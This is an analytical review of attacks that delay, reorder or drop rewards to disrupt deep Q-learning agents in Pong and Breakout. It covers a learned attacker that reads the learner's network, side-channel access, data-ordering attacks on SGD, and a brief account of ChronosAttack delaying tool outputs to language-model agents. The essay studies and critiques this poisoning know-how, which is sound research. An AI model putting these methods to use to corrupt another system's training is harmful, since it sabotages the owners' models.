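The attacker's action is to choose an entry in the store. It learns which entries to choose using its own Q-network, a double duelling network like the learner's, with a separate replay buffer. At each step, the attacker intercepts the learner's new record, adds the true reward to the store, and replaces that reward in the record with one from the store. The learner then trains on a random sample from its buffer, and the attacker scores its own choice and trains too. Because the sample is random, the attacker's state no longer fully determines the learner's next estimates, so the decision process only approximates what happens in the experiments.

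In the shifting attack, the attacker waits until the store is full and then chooses how many of the oldest rewards to discard. The rest go to the learner in their original order. Sarkar and colleagues used a store of eight rewards and let the attacker discard rewards only up to index 4.

In Pong, most of these choices make no difference, because points are so far apart that a store with $\delta = 8$ can contain only zeros over 90% of the time. The attacker makes one meaningful decision per point, which is whether to deliver its reward and, if so, on which of the next few steps.

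### The proxy reward

The attacker's real goal is a low score for the finished policy, which is known only after training. A single reward at the end would make the attacker's credit assignment far harder than the learner's, since it would have to judge every choice it made in an entire training run from one number. Sarkar and colleagues therefore give the attacker a proxy reward at every step. For untargeted attacks it is

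$$\tilde R_t^{\text{att}} = -\sum_{a} \tilde\pi_{t+1}(s_t,a)\,Q_t(s_t,a), \qquad \tilde\pi_{t+1}(s_t,a) = \frac{e^{\tilde Q_{t+1}(s_t,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\tilde Q_{t+1}(s_t,a')}}$$

Here $\tilde Q_{t+1}$ is the attacker's forecast of the learner's next estimates. The attacker does not use the random sample on which the learner trains, so it computes the forecast by updating a copy of $Q_t$ on the records it has recently tampered with. The second formula, a softmax, gives each action a probability that rises with its forecast estimate. The proxy reward is high when the updated learner would favour actions that had low estimates before the update.

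Suppose the learner values staying put at 0.8 and moving up or down at 0.2 each. If an update changes nothing, the softmax gives staying put a probability of about 0.48 and each move 0.26, and the attacker receives a reward of −0.49. If a badly timed reward cuts the estimate for staying put to 0, the probability of staying put falls to 0.29 and the attacker receives −0.37. Real updates are far smaller, but the attacker still prefers those that lower this estimate because they raise its reward.

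Sarkar and colleagues give two reasons why making successive estimates disagree should stop learning. It keeps the learner from building on its earlier updates, and if the learner happens to reach good estimates, the attacker gains by making the next ones worse.

Unlike the real goal, which uses the values that honest training would have produced, the proxy uses the learner's current estimates, which the attacker has already corrupted. If the learner has come to undervalue a good action, the proxy rewards the attacker for pushing the learner back towards it. The attacker can also gain without changing the policy. Because the probabilities add up to 1, lowering all of the learner's estimates by 1 raises the proxy reward by 1 but leaves the best-ranked action the same.

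The softmax also understates small differences between action values. If two actions' values differ by 0.04, it gives them probabilities of 51% and 49%. An update that reverses their order barely affects the proxy reward, even though it changes the learner's behavior, because the learner always takes the higher-valued action when it follows its policy. These flaws may not have mattered much in the untargeted experiments, where random and fixed delays did about as much damage as the learned delay attack.

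Targeted attacks use a different proxy, which gives the attacker +1 if it forecasts that the learner's action probabilities will move closer to the target policy and −1 if it forecasts that they will move further away. Sarkar and colleagues also tried a simple rule that requires no learning by the attacker. In a state where the attacker wants a certain action, it releases the highest stored reward if the learner currently prefers that action and the lowest if it does not. In all other states, it releases a random stored reward.

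### Reading the learner's memory

The learned attacker needs the learner's current network at every step, both as an observation and to compute the forecast. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that the attacker might get it by gaining access to the kernel (the core of the operating system) or by using a side channel, which reveals memory contents indirectly, for example through processor cache use.

Kernel access does not fit the rest of the threat model well. Code with that access can usually write to memory as well as read it, so the attacker could falsify the rewards directly. A side channel fits an attacker who can read but not write. Sarkar and colleagues cite earlier side-channel attacks, including one that tracked autonomous vehicles, but copying a whole Q-network is a much bigger task. A typical network for Atari has more than a million weights, and they change with every update. In their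 experiments, Sarkar and colleagues assume that the attacker has this information and do not test whether a side channel could supply it.

Access to the learner's network is the strongest assumption in the threat model, but only the attacks that consult the network need it. Fixed delays, random reshuffling and random shifting require only control over timing.

### Reordered training data

Supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples labelled with the right answers, has a related weakness. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that changes only the order in which the model receives the examples, leaving the examples and their labels intact. The attacker controls part of the system that supplies the data, such as the file system or the software that picks random samples.

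The attacker does not need to see the model. During the first pass through the data, it records the examples and trains a small model, called a surrogate, on the same batches. Afterwards it ranks the examples by how badly the surrogate does on each one and supplies them in an order such as easiest to hardest.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where normal training reached 90.5% accuracy. Reordering whole batches lowered this to 78–80%. When the examples were regrouped into new batches, the models peaked at 26–31% in the first pass, before the reordering began, and then did little better than guessing. On a set of news articles, reordering whole batches had almost no effect.

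Order matters because each update changes the model to which the next update applies. Let $L_j$ be the error on batch $j$ and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. After $N$ batches, the weights are approximately

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j}\nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1)$$

Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches. It is multiplied by $\eta^2$, so over a fixed number of batches it shrinks faster than the first sum as the learning rate $\eta$ falls.

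A reward delay attack changes the first sum. Reordering a supervised dataset leaves each photograph with its own label, whereas delaying a reward is more like moving a label to the next photograph. The one-step target in the affected record is wrong by $r_t^\alpha - r_t$. The resulting update error is proportional to $\eta$ itself, so a smaller learning rate gives less protection than it would against reordering.

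If a supervised learner could reliably shuffle its own data, it would undo an attack that reorders whole examples. Experience replay doesn't protect DQN from mistimed rewards, because it shuffles whole records and so leaves each misplaced reward attached to the same state and action.

An attacker might be able to use a surrogate instead of reading the learner's memory. If an attacker on the reward channel could also see the learner's states and actions, they could train a copy of the learner on the same tampered records and use the copy's estimates in the proxy reward. Shumailov and colleagues found that a surrogate could be much less accurate than the model under attack and still be good enough for choosing a harmful order.

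## What happened to agents learning Pong and Breakout

Sarkar and colleagues tried their attacks on agents learning the Atari games Pong and Breakout. Agents whose rewards arrived late or out of order failed to learn either game, and it made almost no difference whether the attacker chose the delays carefully, at random or not at all.

### The experiments

The learner was a Double DQN with a duelling network, and in most runs the attacker could hold a reward for up to eight steps. Sarkar and colleagues compared their learned attacker with random reshuffling and a fixed eight-step delay. They also trained agents without an attack.

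After each training episode, Sarkar and colleagues had the agent play test games and scored them using the true rewards. The agent could therefore score well only by playing well, whatever rewards it had received in training.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) lists scores for random play and for a Double DQN trained without interference. The table compares these with the results under attack, which Sarkar and colleagues plot as curves and describe only approximately in words.

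| Agent | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | 1.7 |
| Double DQN, normal training | 20.9 | 418.5 |
| Learned, random or fixed delay | near −21 | near 0 |
| Learned shifting attack | near −20 | far below normal |

The duelling network does about as well as the plain Double DQN when nobody tampers with the rewards. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that the duelling network scores 18.8 in Pong and 411.6 in Breakout, in tests that start partway through a human player's game.

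The fixed delay gave the most surprising of these results because it removes so little information. The agent still received nearly every reward, in the right order and with the right spacing, but its score ended near −21, like those of the agents whose rewards arrived in random order.

Sarkar and colleagues also doubled the maximum delay from 8 steps to 16, which made the attack only very slightly more effective. They conclude that even a fairly short delay can make DQN learning "entirely ineffective".

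### Scores at the bottom of the scale

The lowest possible score in Pong is −21, and a random player gets −20.7. An attack that leaves an agent playing at random has therefore done 99% of the damage any attack could do, since a stronger one could lower the score by only another 0.3 points.

This floor makes it impossible to rank the untargeted delay attacks. The learned attacker may be much stronger than the random one, but both push the score to the bottom, so the test would not show the difference. Likewise, a delay of 16 steps could be far more harmful than one of 8, for example by ruining agents that would otherwise withstand the attack, and the two curves would still look almost the same.

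A score at the floor also doesn't show why the agent failed. The late rewards might have taught it something false, or nothing. An agent that received no rewards would presumably also score about −21, since it would have nothing to learn from. Sarkar and colleagues do not discuss a test without rewards, which would have shown whether a late reward is worse than none.

In Breakout, a score of "nearly zero" could mean that the agent did no better than random play, which scores 1.7. A score of exactly 0 would suggest that training had settled on a useless policy in which the agent never serves the ball. These scores differ by less than two points, while a trained agent scores about 400, so a rough description of the learning curve is not enough to tell which failure occurred.

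The results show that the attacked agents did not learn to play. In Pong, an attacked agent scores over 40 points lower than a normally trained one. That gap is almost the game's whole scoring range, so the finding holds even though scores cannot fall below a fixed minimum.

### Agents that could already play

Sarkar and colleagues also attacked agents that had already learned the games. This test is more informative in one respect, because a skilled agent's score starts far above the minimum and can drop a long way.

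These agents lost their skill. Sarkar and colleagues describe the decline as exponential but do not give a rate in the text. In Pong, an exponential decline would mean that the score's distance from the floor shrinks by the same proportion in each equal stretch of training. An agent that starts at 19 is 40 points above the floor of −21. If that distance halved every hundred episodes, a rate chosen only for illustration, the agent would score −1 after one hundred episodes, −11 after two hundred and −16 after three hundred. Whatever the actual rate, most of the loss in an exponential decline comes early.

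The random and fixed-delay attacks did as much harm as the learned one here too. This is better evidence than the matching scores of the untrained agents, because here a stronger attack could have lowered the score faster. It suggests that reading the learner's network did little to make the learned attack more effective, at least when the only goal was to cause failure.

The test also makes it less likely that late rewards merely slow learning. Slower learning could explain why an untrained agent fails, since it might need more practice than it got, but it would not by itself make an agent that already plays well lose its skill. Something in the continued training must have overwritten what the network had learned.

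Restarting training can itself disturb a trained network, for instance if the agent starts with an empty replay buffer and a high rate of random actions. The proper comparison is an agent that resumes training with its rewards on time. Sarkar and colleagues do not discuss one, so it is hard to tell how much of the early decline came from the attack. But a temporary disturbance is unlikely to explain a lasting collapse.

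### Rewards in the right order

Time stamps are a simple defence that stops an attacker from delivering rewards out of order, but they made little difference against the shifting attack. Agents under the learned shifting attack scored near −20 in Pong and stayed far below the normal level in Breakout. Agents that could already play also lost their skill under the shifting attack, even when the attacker chose at random how many rewards to discard.

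A score of −20 means the agent wins about one point per game, while a random player wins about 0.3. The agent might therefore have learned a little, though it would still lose 21 of every 22 rallies. Sarkar and colleagues give only an approximate score, so the difference may also be due to chance.

The learned attacker did noticeably better than the one that shifted rewards at random, and its lead grew as training went on. The agents facing the learned attacker were already close to the minimum score and had little room to get worse, so the lead most likely grew because the agents with randomly shifted rewards were slowly improving. If so, random shifting slowed learning without stopping it, and those agents might have learned to play with more training.

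The shifting attack removes rewards as well as changing their timing. This complicates Sarkar and colleagues' interpretation of the results as evidence that precise timing matters as well as order. In their pseudocode, the attacker discards every stored reward up to and including the chosen position. If it picks a position from 0 to 4 at random, it discards three of every eight rewards on average. Losing wins and losses at the same rate should not change which policy is best, but it leaves the learner with fewer rewards to learn from. The fixed delay tests timing more cleanly because it discards almost nothing.

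### Teaching the paddle to stay still

In the targeted attacks, the attacker tried to make the agent stay still when it should have moved. Sarkar and colleagues trained a separate network without interference and used every state in which it rated moving above staying still as a target state. The success rate was the share of visits to target states in which the attacked agent stayed still.

The success rate does not have the floor problem, because an agent choosing at random among Pong's six actions would pick any particular one about 17% of the time, leaving an attack plenty of room to do better. The learned attacker clearly beat the random and fixed-delay attackers in both games, and its success rate rose as training continued. The simpler attackers stayed near chance, and in Pong their success rate fell slightly.

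The hand-written rule, which the attacker doesn't have to learn, was also highly effective. Suppose the agent wins a point in Pong and reaches a target state while the +1 is still in the store. If the agent prefers to stay still there, the attacker releases the +1. If it prefers to move, the attacker releases a lower reward, such as a 0. When the store holds a −1, the attacker releases it if the agent prefers to move, and releases a higher reward if the agent prefers to stay still. All these rewards are genuine, but the agent learns to associate winning with staying still and losing with moving.

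The attack worked even though its rule was imprecise. Outside the target states, the attacker releases stored rewards at random, so some are gone before they can be used. The rule also depends on the action the agent currently ranks highest, whereas the learner stores the reward with the action it actually took. Early in training, an agent often acts at random to explore, so some of these rewards must have been stored with actions the attacker didn't intend to reward.

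Longer delays did not help the targeted attacker, whose success rate stayed the same across the maximum delays tested. This is stronger evidence than the similar result for untargeted attacks, because the success rate could still have risen. Being able to wait longer seems to have helped little once the attacker could choose among eight steps.

The learned attacker therefore outperformed random delays only when the attack had a specific target. The targeted results also show that agents can learn from mistimed rewards, since they learned the wrong behavior more thoroughly the longer they trained. An attacker who only wants the agent to fail can delay rewards at random, without reading the learner's memory.

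Among attacks that kept the rewards in sequence, targeted shifting also beat random shifting in both games, by a margin that grew during training.

### Seeds, frames and short delays

Results in deep reinforcement learning can vary widely between runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. Sarkar and colleagues do not say in the text how many times they repeated each experiment. They mention seeds only to explain that fixing one at the start of an episode controls the game's randomness. If every test game used the same seed and the agent always took its highest-ranked action, it would have played the same game each time, and averaging the scores would add no information.

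Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the main result in Pong, because the learned, random and fixed-delay attacks each involved a separate training run and all ended near −21, as did the runs with a longer delay. But a mistake in shared code could produce this pattern. The number of seeds matters more for small differences, such as the learned shifting attack's lead over the random one.

The length of a step is also uncertain. Sarkar and colleagues used NoFrameskip-v4, a version of the games that does not itself repeat the agent's actions, but researchers often add software that repeats each action for four frames. For example, the documentation for EnvPool, a program that runs many games at once, describes its Atari settings as NoFrameskip-v4 combined with such software. At 60 frames a second, a delay of eight steps lasts 0.13 seconds without the repetition and 0.53 seconds with it.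 If the shorter figure is correct, the learner was even more sensitive to timing than it seems.

Sarkar and colleagues report no experiment with a maximum delay below eight steps. In the random attack, individual rewards were often delayed by fewer than eight steps, but they were mixed with others that were delayed longer. The experiments therefore don't show whether a uniform delay of one or two steps would stop an agent from learning Pong, or at what delay between zero and eight steps the damage begins.

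This gap undermines the paper's broadest claim, that "essentially any reshuffling of rewards entirely prevents effective learning". Most steps in Pong have a reward of zero, and swapping two zeros changes nothing. Moving each point by a single step would also count as reshuffling, and Sarkar and colleagues did not test it. Their results support the narrower claim that delays of up to eight steps, whether random, fixed or chosen by a learned attacker, kept this learner from mastering these two games in the training time it had.

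The word "prevents" is also too strong, because training runs are finite. An agent whose curve is still flat when training stops might never learn, or it might need ten times as long. The collapse of the agents that could already play suggests lasting harm, but the apparent progress under random shifting suggests that the attack may only delay learning.

The experiments also cover a narrow range of tasks and learners. Both games involve hitting a ball with a paddle and give rewards rarely. Sarkar and colleagues expect their attacks to carry over easily to other learners in the DQN family, but they tested only one. Their conclusion that current deep reinforcement learning is far from adequately robust is much broader than what they tested, since many deep reinforcement learning methods do not use a one-step target. Other researchers have found learners that cope well with delayed rewards in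 control tasks.

### A conflicting result in Breakout

The fixed-delay result for Breakout conflicts with an earlier experiment on the same game. In *MDP Playground*, Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) built software for making reinforcement-learning tasks harder in controlled ways, such as by delaying every reward by a fixed number of steps. They were studying task difficulty, not attacks, but a fixed delay affects the learner the same way whatever its cause.

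Three learners trained on four Atari games with delays of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps: DQN, its extension Rainbow, and A3C, which trains a policy directly with the help of value estimates. Each learner had five runs of 10 million steps. A step covered four frames, so the longest delay was about half a second.

Delays lowered scores on average, but by very different amounts. The drop was largest in Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid, and smallest in Breakout, where Rajan and colleagues often saw none. Many learning curves with a delay looked just like normal ones.

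*MDP Playground* also checks whether longer delays did more harm, by comparing the games with a simple artificial task in which performance falls as the delay grows. A rank correlation of 1 means that a game's scores put the five delays in the same order as the artificial task did, and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated. For DQN, the correlation was 0.9 in Space Invaders and 0.0 in Breakout. These figures are rough because they compare only five delays, and they measure order, not the size of the drop. But if a delay of eight steps had reduced Breakout scores to nearly zero, the drop would have been clear from the scores themselves.

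The experiments differ in several ways that might explain the conflict:

- Rajan and colleagues tested ordinary DQN, while Sarkar and colleagues used a double duelling network. It is not obvious why the double duelling network should be so much more fragile.
- Rajan and colleagues handed over any outstanding rewards at the end of an episode, so none were lost. This probably matters little in Breakout, because the ball has to travel back from the wall before the player can lose the last life, and few bricks break in the final eight steps.
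- Rajan and colleagues measured the average reward over the whole of training, while Sarkar and colleagues used separate test games. An agent that scored close to zero in test games would be unlikely to look normal throughout training.
- Sarkar and colleagues may have trained for fewer steps or with less suitable settings. Their pseudocode leaves the discount factor out of the one-step target, for example, although this may just be an omission in the write-up, since the formula in the main text includes it.

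None of these differences is a convincing explanation. Rajan and colleagues ran five seeds and tested several delays, so their result deserves more weight on fixed delays in Breakout. They think Breakout tolerates extra delay because its rewards already come long after the actions that earn them. If so, Pong should also tolerate some delay, since its points come well after the decisive stroke, but they did not test Pong. They also did not test random reshuffling or dropped rewards, so their work does not contradict Sarkar and colleagues' results on those.

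Single runs can also mislead on the artificial task. Across 100 seeds with a delay of only two steps, DQN's results varied enormously, and some agents still did well. An experimenter who ran one seed could have concluded either that a two-step delay ruins learning or that it does no harm.

### Later work

No one seems to have published a replication of the Pong and Breakout experiments from 2023 to 2026, or extended them directly to other games or learners. Research on reward poisoning in those years mostly studied attackers who change the size of a reward, as in Xu and Singh's targeted attack.

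The closest later attack, *ChronosAttack* (2026), targets language models. *ChronosAttack* considers an agent that calls on outside tools, such as a search engine, whose answers arrive at different times. The attacker can delay each answer by up to a set limit, which changes the order in which the agent processes them. The attacker cannot alter, remove or duplicate answers, and so has less power than one who can drop rewards. The attacker might gain this control through a compromised scheduler, as with the robots in Sarkar and colleagues' threat model. But the attack delays tool outputs, not training rewards, so it does not test whether late rewards stop an agent from learning.

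## Why a mistimed reward misleads one-step learning

The experiments by Sarkar and colleagues show that delayed rewards stopped their agents from learning, but not how. A theorem about Q-learning explains much of how this happens, but it predicts less damage than they observed, at least when the delays are random.

### What the learner converges to

The usual proofs that Q-learning works assume that the reward in a record depends only on the state and action in that record. Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, do without this assumption. They consider a learner with a finite table in which every pair of state and action keeps recurring, long-run averages settle down, and the step size for each entry shrinks as visits to it accumulate. Its estimates converge to the solution of

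$$Q(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $\bar r(s,a)$ is the average reward in the records that contain $s$ and $a$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the share of those records in which the next state is $s'$. Kara and Yüksel state the result for costs that the learner minimizes, which only reverses the signs.

This is the Bellman equation, except that the average recorded reward replaces the average reward the action earned. The learner still reaches the right values in the end if an attack leaves every average $\bar r(s,a)$ unchanged, but if the attack changes the averages, it learns the correct values for the wrong problem. Kara and Yüksel apply their theorem to problems such as partly hidden states, not to attacks. The calculations about late rewards below use the theorem but are not from their paper, and the toy problem is an illustration, not a published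 experiment.

### A fixed delay in a toy problem

Suppose every reward arrives $d$ steps late. The record for step $t$ then contains $r_{t-d}$, and the average becomes

$$\bar r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\,r_{t-d} \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,r_{t-d} \mid s_t = s\,]$$

In a given state $s_t$, the reward arriving now, $r_{t-d}$, cannot depend on the present action $a_t$, because the environment has already produced that reward and the agent chooses $a_t$ by looking only at $s_t$. Two actions in the same state can still get different values, but only because they lead to different states.

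The reward for an action arrives $d$ steps later, and the agent records it for the state it has reached by then. Bootstrapping can carry the credit back to the right action only if that state still depends on what the agent did.

Suppose an agent starts in state A, where going left earns +1 and going right earns −1. Either way, it then passes through eight waiting states, where it has no choices and earns nothing, before the episode ends. When rewards arrive on time, going left has a value of 1 and going right has a value of −1, a gap of 2.

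If every reward arrives two steps late, both actions are recorded with a reward of 0, and the +1 or −1 is recorded for the second waiting state. If both actions lead to the same waiting states, the second state's record mixes wins and losses. When the agent goes left half the time, that state's average reward is 0, so left and right both have a value of 0. When it goes left 90% of the time, the average is 0.8, and both actions have a value of $0.8\gamma^2$. The two actions have equal values however often the agent goes left, so it has no reason to prefer left.

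The result changes if left and right lead to separate sets of waiting states. The reward in the second waiting state is then always +1 on the left and −1 on the right. Left has a value of $\gamma^2$ and right $-\gamma^2$, a gap of $2\gamma^2$, or 1.96 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The delay is the same as before, but it now shrinks the gap by only 2%.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the state preserves a trace of the action until the reward arrives. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) make the same point about delayed rewards in general, writing that states "have to code the reward" for the standard theory to apply. For an environment that gives all its reward at the end of an episode, they construct such states by adding the running total of rewards earned so far to each state, so that the final reward depends only on the last state and action.

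Han, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, study a related problem, in which the environment pays a lump sum every few steps for everything the agent did since the last payment. They identify three ways in which this misleads a one-step learner:

- The value of a state comes to depend on which older policies filled the replay buffer. The toy problem shows this too, because the second waiting state is worth 0 or 0.8 depending on how often the agent used to go left.
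- The estimates can settle on wrong values even when all the data comes from the current policy. Han and colleagues construct a case in which the agent already plays optimally and the next update misleads it.
- The recorded reward jumps between 0 and a large sum, which makes the updates noisy.

They also prove that the correct values are the only solution to the one-step target when the value function takes as input everything that has happened since the last reward arrived. One-step learning can therefore handle late rewards if it has enough memory. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) describes the effect of leaving out that memory as an offset term added to the Q-learning update.

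### What the screen shows in Pong and Breakout

In Pong, play restarts after each point. Under a fixed delay of eight steps, the +1 for a win and the −1 for a loss arrive after the point is over. If the screen then looks the same after a win as after a loss, Pong resembles the toy problem with shared waiting states, and the agent cannot learn that winning a point is better than losing one.

How quickly the trace of a point disappears depends on the network's input. If a state consists of four images, one per step, then the state three steps after a point still includes the image in which the ball went past a paddle. A delay of up to three steps might therefore do little harm, but after eight steps that image is no longer in the state. Sarkar and colleagues describe the game's states as colour images of 210 by 160 pixels, and if their network received only one at a time, the trace would disappear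 even sooner. Other differences between states after wins and losses, such as the positions of the paddles or the direction of the next serve, could still let the network assign some credit correctly.

Even without any trace, the values in Pong would not be completely flat. A random player loses about 98% of its points, so the average reward arriving after a restart is about −0.97. Discounting makes a later loss count for less, so the learner has a reason to return the ball and delay the next restart. Returning the ball will also win it some points, and as wins came to balance losses, the average reward after a restart would reach zero and the incentive to delay would fade. The theorem therefore predicts that a table-based learner with a fixed delay would fail to master Pong but would still climb well above −21, which was roughly where Sarkar and colleagues' agents ended up.

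Breakout should be easier. When the paddle hits the ball, the ball flies up, breaks a brick and comes down. Eight steps after the brick breaks, the ball is usually still in play and the brick is missing from the wall. A miss leads to a different screen, with no ball. The later states thus differ depending on what the agent did, much like the separate waiting states in the toy problem, so a fixed delay should do little harm. Rajan and colleagues likewise found that delays of up to eight steps often made no difference in Breakout. This makes the near-zero Breakout scores under a fixed delay harder to explain.

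### Delays drawn at random

Suppose instead that the attacker delays each reward by 0 to 8 steps, with each delay equally likely and chosen without looking at the state or action. In the toy problem, one reward in nine arrives on time. The average recorded reward is 1/9 for going left and −1/9 for going right.

With shared waiting states, the other eight ninths of the rewards add the same amount to the value of both actions. The gap is therefore 2/9, or about 0.22. It is much smaller than 2, but left still ranks first. With separate waiting states, the late rewards count as well, slightly discounted:

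$$\frac{2}{9}\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^8) \approx 1.92$$

The table compares the gaps at $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Arrival of rewards | Gap, shared waiting states | Gap, separate waiting states |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Always two steps late | 0 | 1.96 |
| Always eight steps late | 0 | 1.85 |
| Zero to eight steps late at random | 0.22 | 1.92 |

A random delay does less harm than a fixed one to a learner without memory because some rewards still reach the right record, even though their order and spacing change. In Pong, a state of four images would preserve a trace for delays of zero to three steps. These are four of the nine possible delays, so about 44% of the difference between winning and losing a point would survive. A longer training run should then produce a good player.

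The theory thus predicts that random delays should slow learning but not prevent it entirely. It also predicts that a fixed delay of eight steps should hurt more than random delays of up to eight steps. We can't check this second prediction against Sarkar and colleagues' results, because both attacks drove the scores down to the minimum.

### From slow learning to failure

Several things that the toy problem leaves out could make up the difference between this prediction and the scores near −21.

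Sarkar and colleagues' random attack drops any reward it does not pick in time. If the store always held eight rewards, a new one would have a one in eight chance of going out on time, slightly better than one in nine. It would miss all nine of its chances with probability $(7/8)^9$, or about 30%. But losing 30% of wins and 30% of losses shrinks the averages without changing their order. Dropping could cause complete failure only if the attacker singled out the non-zero rewards, as the learned attacker could. The random attacker did not single them out, and the fixed delay drops almost nothing.

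Random delays add noise to the recorded rewards. After going left, the toy learner records +1 once in nine visits and 0 otherwise. If it averages over $n$ visits to each action, the gap between the two averages has a standard deviation of $4/(9\sqrt{n})$. The learner needs about sixteen visits to each action for the gap to be twice its standard deviation, whereas one visit each would be enough without delays. That slows learning considerably, but Atari agents train for millions of steps. Experience replay makes the noise worse because a DQN uses the same record several times, and eight updates on one misleading record provide no more evidence than one update.

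Kara and Yüksel's theorem covers learning with a table of values and shrinking step sizes. A DQN approximates the values with a neural network, and its step size typically stays above some minimum. Its estimates therefore keep fluctuating, and an error in one state spreads to others that look similar. These errors need not shrink when the gaps between the actions' values do. Wang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.04 in Seaquest. If random delays cut that gap to a ninth, it would be less than 0.005, and small errors in the network could easily reverse the ranking of the actions.

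Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates a one-step learner needs to correct its estimates can grow exponentially with the delay. In Pong, credit already has to travel back about twenty steps to the decisive stroke, and an attack can add as many as eight more. An agent might therefore learn too slowly to show any progress before training stops.

Short training cannot explain why agents that already played well lost their skill. Under random delays, a table-based learner would keep its good policy, because its best actions would still have the highest values even as the gaps between action values shrank. Under a fixed delay with shared waiting states, each visit would shrink the gap by a fraction $\alpha$. The gap would therefore decline exponentially, but the agent would keep choosing the right action until the gap was too small to distinguish from noise.

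Of the four, approximation is the best candidate because it applies to both new and trained agents and to every form of delay, but this is still a guess. Training a table-based learner on a simplified Pong with the same delays would help test it, because if that learner also failed, a neural network could not be the cause.

### An attacker who watches the actions

So far the delays have not depended on the agent's actions. An attacker who chooses each delay based on the action can do more than shrink the gap.

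In a variant of the toy problem, the agent passes through only two waiting states before each return to A. The attacker holds each reward for three steps, until the agent is back in A, and then looks at the agent's new action. If the agent has switched from right to left, the attacker delivers the stored −1. If it has switched from left to right, the attacker delivers the stored +1. If it has repeated its last action, the attacker drops the reward and the agent receives 0.

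Suppose the agent goes left with probability $p$, independently each time. A left turn follows a right turn with probability $1-p$, so the averages are

$$\bar r(A,\text{left}) = -(1-p), \qquad \bar r(A,\text{right}) = p$$

Now going right ranks above going left by exactly 1, whatever $p$ is. The agent learns to take the losing action even though every reward it receives is genuine and at most three steps late. The gap does not shrink as the agent comes to prefer right, and when it occasionally tries left, it nearly always receives −1.

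This attacker needs to see only the action, not the learner's network. The hand-written rule of Sarkar and colleagues works similarly. Random delays cannot steer an agent in this way, because over many visits they affect every action equally.

An attacker can reverse a ranking only when it is holding a suitable reward. In the toy problem, a new one arrives every three steps. In Pong, the points are far more than eight steps apart, so the attacker cannot save a −1 from one rally and deliver it when the agent wins the next. It can still wait after a point until the agent makes a particular move, then release the reward. This teaches the agent something false about how to move just after a restart, but it does not make winning look worse than losing.

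### Learning from the whole return

A policy gradient learner that uses whole episodes reacts differently, because it credits an action with every reward that arrives afterwards. It doesn't need the reward to be in the right record. Suppose there is no discounting, and the attacker delivers every reward before the episode ends. The return that the learner computes for step $t$ is then

$$\tilde G_t = G_t + B_t$$

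Here $G_t$ is the true return from step $t$ onwards, and $B_t$ is the sum of the rewards that the agent earned before step $t$ and has not yet received. The second term is an error, because the action at step $t$ had nothing to do with those rewards. But it causes no bias. The contents of the store at step $t$ are already settled when the agent picks $a_t$, so $B_t$ multiplies every possible action's gradient by the same number, and on average these contributions cancel:

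$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The learner therefore moves in the right direction on average, with some extra noise. In the toy problem, it always credits left with +1 and right with −1, no matter how long the delay is and even if the waiting states are the same.

The argument holds as it stands if delays don't depend on the agent's actions. Without discounting, it holds even against an attacker who watches the actions, because changing when a reward arrives doesn't change the sum. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove a closely related theorem. Moving rewards around within an undiscounted episode leaves every policy's expected total the same, so the best policies stay the best, even if the new positions depend on the entire course of the episode. However, a Q-learner whose states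 lack the necessary memory may still fail to find those policies.

The protection has several limits:

- *The end of the episode.* A reward that the attacker drops or delays past the end no longer counts towards the right return. In a full game of Pong, a delay of eight steps affects only the last point. If the learner treats each rally as a separate episode, the same delay pushes every reward into the next rally, and the agent gets the credit or blame for the wrong one.
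- *Discounting.* If delays ignore actions, discounting shrinks the useful part of the signal by the same average factor for every action, which leaves the direction unchanged. An attacker who delays rewards more after some actions than after others can introduce a bias. With a maximum delay of eight steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, no reward loses more than 8% of its weight, so the bias is usually small.
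- *Learned values.* Many policy gradient methods save time by replacing part of the return with a value estimate. If that estimate comes from one-step targets, the problem with missing memory returns.

Some learners fall between the two extremes and add up several actual rewards before using an estimate. A target with three rewards can include one that arrives two steps late. In the toy problem, including it restores the gap of 1.96, even with shared waiting states.

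### Adding random amounts and moving rewards

Adding random amounts to rewards, as in the random-time attack of Xu and colleagues, often does little harm. If these amounts don't depend on the state or action, they shift the average $\bar r(s,a)$ equally for every action, so the gap between left and right in the toy problem is still 2.

Moving a reward is also a kind of addition, but a far more damaging one. In the toy problem, a two-step delay is equivalent to adding −1 whenever the agent goes left and +1 whenever it goes right, then adding the opposite amounts two steps later. The first addition exactly cancels the true reward at the step where the learner needs it. Random additions of the same size sometimes cancel the reward and sometimes double it, but the delay cancels it every time, without the attacker having to look at the reward.

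### Absorbing a constant delay

A constant delay does not make the problem itself unsolvable. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, consider observations that arrive late, actions that take effect late and costs that the agent incurs now but pays later. They show that a decision problem with constant delays reduces to one without delays that differs only in the size of its state space, and they give a second result for random delays. Their starting point is that an agent can collect a cost at a different step from the one that caused it, as long as the discounting is right. For a constant reward delay $d$, this takes one line:

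$$\sum_t \gamma^{t+d} r_t = \gamma^d \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

The delay multiplies every policy's return by the same factor, about 0.92 for eight steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the best policy is still the best. But a Q-learner's states contain too little information for it to find that policy.

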